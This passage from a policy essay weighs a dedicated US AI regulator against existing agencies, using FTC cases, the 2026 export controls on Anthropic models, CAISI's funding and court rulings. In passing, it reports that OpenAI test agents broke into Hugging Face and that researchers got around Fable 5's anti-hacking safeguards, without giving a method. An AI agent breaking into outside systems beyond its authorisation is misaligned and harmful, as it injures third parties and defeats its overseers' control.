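The fifth case, against Rytr, split the commissioners three to two. The company sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating customer reviews, and some subscribers had allegedly produced tens of thousands of them. The majority argued that Rytr gave people the means to deceive and that offering the feature was itself unfair. The settlement banned the company from selling any service for writing reviews. The case mattered more for AI policy than the other four because the FTC held the maker of a tool responsible for what customers might do with it.

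None of the five cases involved a leading AI developer. In March 2023, an advocacy group asked the FTC to halt further releases of OpenAI's GPT models, and that July the agency sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for information. When Khan left 18 months later, the FTC had brought no case against the company.

### Harms that are already here

Many AI ethics researchers distrusted the 2023 campaign for a frontier regulator because they thought it emphasized the wrong harms. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training large models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that hypothetical risks were distracting people from the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. A licensing system for future models would not help a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects today. Companies that call for a new agency may also benefit from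 the time it takes to create one. In August 2023 EPIC, the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech, three groups critical of the technology industry, published principles that began with vigorous enforcement of existing laws, arguing that time was short.

Yet several of these critics also want a new regulator. Joy Buolamwini, who showed that commercial face-analysis software made the most errors on darker-skinned women, joined three other computer scientists in 2020 in proposing a federal office for facial recognition, modeled on the FDA. EPIC has campaigned for years for a federal data protection agency. Existing agencies can start enforcement at once, but a regulator with power over products before release could have made Rite Aid prove that its system worked before any employee acted on an alert. These critics reject a regulator concerned only with catastrophes, or one that Congress treats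 as a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

### Rules for uses: IBM and Google

Some large companies also opposed a new agency in 2023. IBM had proposed "precision regulation" in 2020, and its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, defended the idea at the Senate hearing where Sam Altman asked for licensing. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Montgomery said a chatbot that recommends restaurants affects people very differently from a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job, even though the same model could power both. Under IBM's proposal, companies would have to disclose when people were dealing with AI and assess high-risk systems for bias. Later in 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued against both licensing and shielding AI companies from liability.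 IBM sells AI to businesses and publishes open models, so it would have borne some of the cost of a licensing system.

Google told the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred a "hub-and-spoke" approach to a "Department of AI". NIST would be the hub, giving technical advice to banking, health care and other sector regulators, which know their own industries.

Neither proposal addresses the harm a model can cause before anyone in a regulated industry uses it, a gap that worries supporters of a dedicated regulator. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No bank, hospital or employer had deployed the agents, so no sectoral regulator had an obvious reason to monitor them.

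### The free-market case

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the loudest opponent of licensing among investors. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in a June 2023 essay that sincere campaigners against AI risk were giving cover to large companies that wanted the government to protect them from competition. A licence application might cost Google and a ten-person startup similar amounts, but only the startup would struggle to pay. The firm invests in startups and has its own reasons to dislike such costs, but the worry is reasonable because OpenAI and Microsoft, which could easily have afforded a licence, were asking for licensing at the time.

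Free-market critics also argue that requiring approval delays useful products. If a diagnostic program waits a year for permission, the patients it would have helped that year are hard to identify, while the victims of a bad product that officials approved are easy to see. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Economists have made this argument about drug approval since the 1970s, and it would apply to any AI regulator that blocks releases by default.

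Critics also object that licensing regulates harms that may never happen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", in which companies can release products by default and courts, recalls and consumer law deal with problems as they appear. He points out that the federal government already has more than 400 departments and agencies, many of them working on AI. Thierer's approach depends on society being able to recover from mistakes, so it is persuasive for a chatbot that gives misleading tax advice but much less so for a model that helps someone start an epidemic. People often disagree about licensing because they disagree about how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is.

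Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, worries more about politics. Chinese officials began with a registry of algorithms and gradually turned it into a licensing system, withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute, fears that an American administration could likewise move from asking for safeguards against hacking to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He prefers voluntary testing by CAISI. The comparison is strained, because China censored the internet long before it registered algorithms, and American companies can go to court over free speech. But the power to withhold approval does give a government leverage over developers, and it can have such leverage without a licensing law. Weeks after Loesel wrote, the Commerce Department restricted Mythos under an existing statute.

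These groups do want Congress to act against state AI laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only as a single statute that preempts state rules. Enforcement advocates, by contrast, generally want states to stay involved, and states can also rely on existing law. In October 2026, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

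Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who became chair of the Commerce Committee in 2025, made much of this case in Congress. He compared AI to the internet of the 1990s, which he argued flourished because the Clinton administration regulated it lightly. In 2025 he championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill. That September he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would have let AI companies apply for renewable two-year waivers from federal rules that impeded their work. Khan, by contrast, wanted existing agencies to apply their rules to AI without exception.

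### The White House framework of March 2026

The Trump administration adopted most of the free-market position in the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of legislative recommendations published on March 20. It recommends that Congress not create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and instead support "sector-specific AI applications" through existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also recommends that Congress set up regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under relaxed rules, and preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

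CSET (2026), a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the recommendations do not bind Congress or any agency and that frontier risks are not a major focus. The White House asks only that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for their risks. It also wants to stop states from regulating AI development. CSET infers that the administration would prefer that Congress ban such state rules without writing federal ones. That would leave AI development with almost no regulation beyond general law. The wording does leave room for a body that tests models or orders a temporary halt without writing general rules, since it might not count as a "rulemaking body".

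### Two reports from Congress

In May 2024 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties sought a middle position in a roadmap based on nine closed forums with company executives, researchers and advocates. They asked the Senate's committees to check whether existing laws, including those on consumer protection and civil rights, worked for AI and to fill any gaps, but did not propose a new regulator. They also called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and backed funding for NIST and its new AI Safety Institute. Civil society groups complained that the senators had been specific about funding but left the rules vague.

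In December 2024, a House task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats recommended that sectoral regulators keep the main responsibility for AI in their fields, that Congress give them the necessary expertise, and that legislation proceed in small steps. Jay Obernolte, who led the group with Ted Lieu, contrasted this approach with creating a new bureaucracy and a universal licence.

Obernolte has since sponsored the FRONTIER Act and Lieu the AI Kill Switch Act, each of which would give a federal department direct power over frontier models. This suggests that two of the best-informed members of Congress no longer think sectoral regulators are enough, though it doesn't mean they have given up on those regulators.

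### The FTC under new management

The main objection to relying on existing agencies is that enforcement depends on who runs them. A broad statute like the FTC Act gives the chair wide discretion over which cases to bring. Trump made Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in the Rytr case, chair of the FTC in January 2025 and dismissed the two Democratic commissioners that March. By December, only two of the commission's five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

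Under Ferguson, the FTC continued to pursue deception cases. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when the agency put the accuracy at 53%. It also pursued a company for claiming that its conversational AI could replace human customer service staff, a case that Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) describes as a traditional deception claim. In September 2025 the agency demanded information from seven companies about how companion chatbots affect children. An FTC chair from either party would probably have done much of this.

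The FTC later set aside the Rytr order. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Rytr was the first result, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Mark Meador accept that a company can break the law by giving others the means to deceive, but only if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. The 2024 complaint showed none of these and did not even allege that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

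That is a good legal argument, and the missing reviews were a weakness in the case. But the commissioners also cited the President's AI policy as a reason for dropping the order, so a change of president helped undo a settlement the company had already accepted. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a move from targeting the technology to targeting conduct, such as publishing fake reviews. Under that approach, the developer of a general-purpose model would rarely be held responsible for a customer's fraud.

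Ferguson also found new uses for the statute. On July 1, 2026, after a December 2025 executive order, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Policy Statement* (2026) explains that, under the FTC's theory, a company may deceive customers if it presents its AI as accurate or objective but alters the outputs in ways that do not fit that description. The FTC (2026) directed the statement partly at Colorado's AI law, which was meant to prevent discrimination, and called such a law "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation.

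Groups on both sides of the enforcement debate objected to the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urged the agency to withdraw the statement and return to protecting consumers. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Thierer and a colleague shared the FTC's dislike of differing state rules but warned that Section 5 was not a "blank check" for policing speech. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the White House's March framework, which asked Congress to stop the government from pressing AI companies to alter content for ideological reasons.

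The largest change came after the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, a senior official said the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, and planned to demand information from them and from METR, a nonprofit that tests models (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

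Ferguson can defend both this investigation and his position on Rytr. Rytr's customers might have misused its product, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes Ferguson's view that a company is responsible when it tells a tool to do something and the tool does it. Ferguson also thinks Congress should see whether existing law is sufficient before passing anything new. But in 2024 he argued for giving the AI industry space to develop, and less than a year before the investigation he cited the burden on innovation as a reason to drop an order. The agency's priorities had changed a second time without a new law or chair.

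The investigation will test how far the FTC Act extends to frontier AI. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel documents and testimony. To win a case, it would have to show that a developer misled consumers or caused them substantial injury, but the known victim of the attack is another technology company. Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which is negotiating voluntary safety commitments with the companies he is investigating. The FTC has no deadline and often closes investigations without publishing its findings.

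## Legal power, expertise, capture and coordination: testing the two cases

### Old statutes after Loper Bright

If the FTC sues over the Hugging Face attack, a judge will decide whether a 1914 statute covers what OpenAI's agents did. Until 2024, the agency's own view would have carried more weight. Under the Chevron doctrine, named after a 1984 case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent or unclear on the question. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves. They can still draw on an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently, which puts agencies whose position on AI changes with each administration at a disadvantage.

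The Supreme Court's ruling overturning *Chevron* threatens old laws applied to AI more than it would a new law with explicit powers. Congress wasn't considering AI agents in 1914, so an agency that applies a law from that year to them is open to challenge. But the justices also held that where Congress has given an agency discretion, courts should respect that choice and check only that the agency stays within its limits and explains its decisions. A law that required an office to decide which models need testing would leave judges much less to reinterpret. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, said in FedScoop's *Chevron's downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws* that the ruling strengthened the case for an AI agency, because Congress now has to name the body that will interpret and update the rules.

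This argument is sound but easy to overstate. *After Chevron* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that courts still defer to agencies on many findings of fact and discretionary decisions. Whether a company lied about its chatbot is mostly a question of fact, so ordinary deception cases should survive. A new statute would not end the litigation either, because developers could still dispute what counts as a frontier model.

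### Eighteen days in June

The export controls on Anthropic are the best test so far of applying an old statute to a frontier model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

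At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company had to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, or face criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered even its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

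On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organizations but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, which Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates to June 30, withdrew all the controls. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1.

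The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited: one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick used them to restrict citizens of every foreign country, including allies, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

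It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the exporter releases the technology itself. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the model's code or numerical weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy. The essay finds this weak, because the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been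 unnecessary if the law already covered it.

### What Anthropic could do about it

Anthropic had no published standard to meet. The June 12 letter did not explain which abilities were unacceptable or what the company had to fix. Federal law exempts export control decisions from the usual requirements for public rulemaking and hearings, and from the usual route to court. The exemption covers the section on judicial review on which the Supreme Court based Loper Bright. A company can still argue that officials acted outside their statute or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. A company gets a formal hearing if the department tries to fine it, so Anthropic's surest way to get one was to disobey the order. Export regulations generally allow an appeal to the under secretary who runs the export bureau, but that official's boss had signed the letter.

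That under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but not these letters. Kessler also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing process in Trump's June order.

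The argument that existing power sufficed starts from the speed of the response, since no new agency could have been set up in time. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless, presents the government's case that if a jailbreak could give foreign hackers a weapon, officials should stop access first and argue about the details later. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable and acted only after it refused. Less than three weeks later, the model was publicly available again with an extra safeguard, which Anthropic reports blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time.

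Anthropic disputes that there was an emergency. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outsiders who obtain the Amazon report can check it. If it is right, the controls took a product off the market but left the ability within hackers' reach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but calls the letter "standardless", and notes reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon was also in court with Anthropic at the time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that nobody could tell whether the motive was safety or dislike of the company.

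The courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel it, arguing that it went beyond the statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department withdrew the order a week later, which gives a judge a reason not to rule. Anthropic chose to negotiate, as most companies in its position would, since even a quick lawsuit takes longer than 18 days. The power therefore works whether or not it is lawful, which I think is the strongest argument for replacing it with a statute.

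The bills before Congress would each have changed the episode differently. Under the July version of FRONTIER, Lutnick would have needed to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding at a quick hearing. A jailbreak that exposed minor flaws probably would not have met that standard, but one that gave users a working weapon against a power grid might have. MONITOR would have moved the argument to before June 9, when Anthropic had no customers yet to cut off. SAFE would have put government evaluators inside the company during development, so officials would not have had to rely on Amazon for the warning. But a statute restrains officials only if it stops them from using other legal powers instead. FRONTIER would have done that only for imminent catastrophes, so a future secretary could claim to be acting on a lesser danger and send another export letter.

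### Expertise

Kessler attributed the government's technical assessment to CAISI. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Published results would help outsiders judge between the two accounts. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

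CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that the administration had first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, for the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief to leave in about a year. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI safety, left around the same time.

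Money is part of the problem. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts CAISI's operating budget for fiscal 2026 at $10 million, the same as in the two previous years. At $250,000 a person including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute, which started at about the same time, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The comparison slightly overstates Britain's advantage, because CAISI can borrow experts from the NSA and the national laboratories, and NIST has other money for AI research. Even so, the United States, where most frontier developers are based, spends far less than Britain on its main civilian testing body.

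Salaries explain less of the gap than one might expect. The British institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is roughly the ceiling for ordinary federal salaries and far below what AI companies pay. It still recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They got a well-funded team, early access to models and steady political support. None of these requires regulatory powers, and the institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. Its recruiting record therefore supports the case for a strong hub at least as well as the case for a regulator.

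A new body could hire well if Congress paid for it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 with its own funding and pay scale, had nearly a thousand employees by late 2012. But it took functions and some staff from seven existing agencies, and an AI regulator might do the same to CAISI, the FTC and the FDA. Far fewer people can test frontier models than can examine banks. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and let it exceed normal federal pay. FRONTIER, as introduced in July, dropped both provisions and gave the work to a new office, which seems the worst combination. A later administration could also try to cut a new regulator's staff, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it tried to dismiss about 90% of the Bureau's employees.

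### Who captures whom

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A few large companies gain a lot from a favorable rule and will work hard for it, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this, since a license is a barrier to entry and existing companies know most about what the tests should measure.

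Rules can help large companies even when nobody needs a licence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the websites that Europeans used before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, sites had cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%, mostly by dropping smaller ones. The vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share. The effect later faded, and AI developers are not web vendors, but the study shows that a law can favor a company that didn't ask for it. FRONTIER tries to avoid this with its revenue tiers, so Andreessen Horowitz's objection on behalf of startups is strong against a licence for everyone but rather weak against that bill.

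Studies of AI lobbying measure effort better than results. Public Citizen, a consumer group, used federal disclosure forms to count more than 3,400 people who lobbied on AI in 2023, over twice as many as the year before, but the count doesn't show whether their lobbying changed anything. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about, and ten described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than a licence that shuts out rivals. These interviews are a small sample of opinion and don't measure capture, but they suggest that leaving AI to existing agencies would not protect against industry influence, since a company that wants to avoid rules gets what it wants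 if Congress writes none.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example of the risk in letting companies check themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it lacks the staff. On the MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. Boeing gave the software more control over the plane during development, and key FAA officials did not understand the change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. House investigators later published a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who do such checks.

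The independent verification organizations in FRONTIER and MONITOR would be separate companies, so their staff would not answer to the developer's managers, but the organizations would still want the developer's business. An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the payment matters. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied several hundred factories that had to hire pollution auditors. For half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could adopt the same system for AI, but a bill that lets a developer choose and pay its evaluator, as Anthropic's leaked draft did, would leave out the random assignment and central payment.

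Existing agencies are open to capture too. Ferguson's double role at the FTC and on the Super Intelligence Force is one sign of it. The Commerce Department, where the main bills would put the AI regulator, exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought it favored promotion over regulation. A standalone AI commission would avoid that conflict, but unlike the FTC, which deals with most of the economy, it would meet the same few companies every day.

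### Independence after Slaughter

A commission's other advantage was supposed to be independence from the President. In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal except for causes such as neglect of duty, and Congress built dozens of agencies on that model. The independent oversight body that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 relied on that model remaining lawful. On June 29, 2026, the Court ended the protection by six votes to three in Trump v. Slaughter, a case brought by one of the FTC commissioners Trump had dismissed.

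Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists what the majority counted as executive power: issuing binding rules on private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator would need at least one of these powers to regulate. A purely advisory commission might still have members protected from removal, but it could not stop the release of an AI system.

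The Federal Reserve remains an exception. In Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court refused to let Trump remove the Fed governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook answer the charges. The Court has justified treating the Fed differently by its distinct history, which reaches back to the early national banks and which an AI commission founded in 2027 would lack. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy deserves this protection.

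Congress still has weaker tools. It can require Senate confirmation, which gives senators some influence over who runs a regulator. FRONTIER's original text did not require it and let the Commerce Secretary alone appoint the under secretary in charge. Congress can also require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes a member of the minority party. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to block a model. If a President dismissed the two minority members, the remaining three could not block a disfavored company's model. The rule would protect companies from a vindictive President better than it would protect the public from a negligent one, because the three members could not block a dangerous model either.

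That weakens one argument for a commission without strengthening the case for existing agencies, because the President can now dismiss FTC commissioners as well. The remaining argument is about procedure. A President can replace the people who run a regulator, but their replacements still have to follow a statute that sets a threshold, requires written reasons and lets a company go to court. Lutnick's letters show how much discretion officials have without such a statute.

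### Europe's office and Britain's regulators

The European Union chose a dedicated body to oversee the largest models and national authorities to oversee most uses of AI. Its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff by 2025, sits inside the European Commission. The office can demand documents, test models and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Its power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills.

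The Office has barely used these powers, so nobody can yet judge whether they make AI safer. The rest of the system also has coordination problems. Many member countries were late in naming their authorities, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The EU's law also could not guarantee access to an American model. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the export controls blocked it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

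Britain came closer to what American defenders of existing agencies want. In a 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, under the laws they already had. Four regulators, covering competition, privacy, communications and finance, coordinate through a joint forum, and the AI Security Institute provides technical advice. The approach was quick and cheap, but it left gaps. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, warned in 2023 that no regulator clearly covered some important uses, including much of recruitment. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, investigated the social network X over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. It could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the images, because the online safety law did not cover that kind of chatbot. In 2024 the Labour government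 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by January 2026.

Americans have mostly used the European and British examples to support what they already believed. Vice President JD Vance warned a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and Ted Cruz has often cited Europe as the model to avoid. Google's hub-and-spoke proposal resembled the British arrangement. Supporters of the current bills rarely credit Brussels, but SAFE and FRONTIER share the AI Office's basic design. Both would place a regulator inside a larger executive body and give it powers over models, without a general licensing requirement. The Office's first contested order against a developer would be better evidence than either side now has, especially if a court has to decide whether the Office's experts were right.
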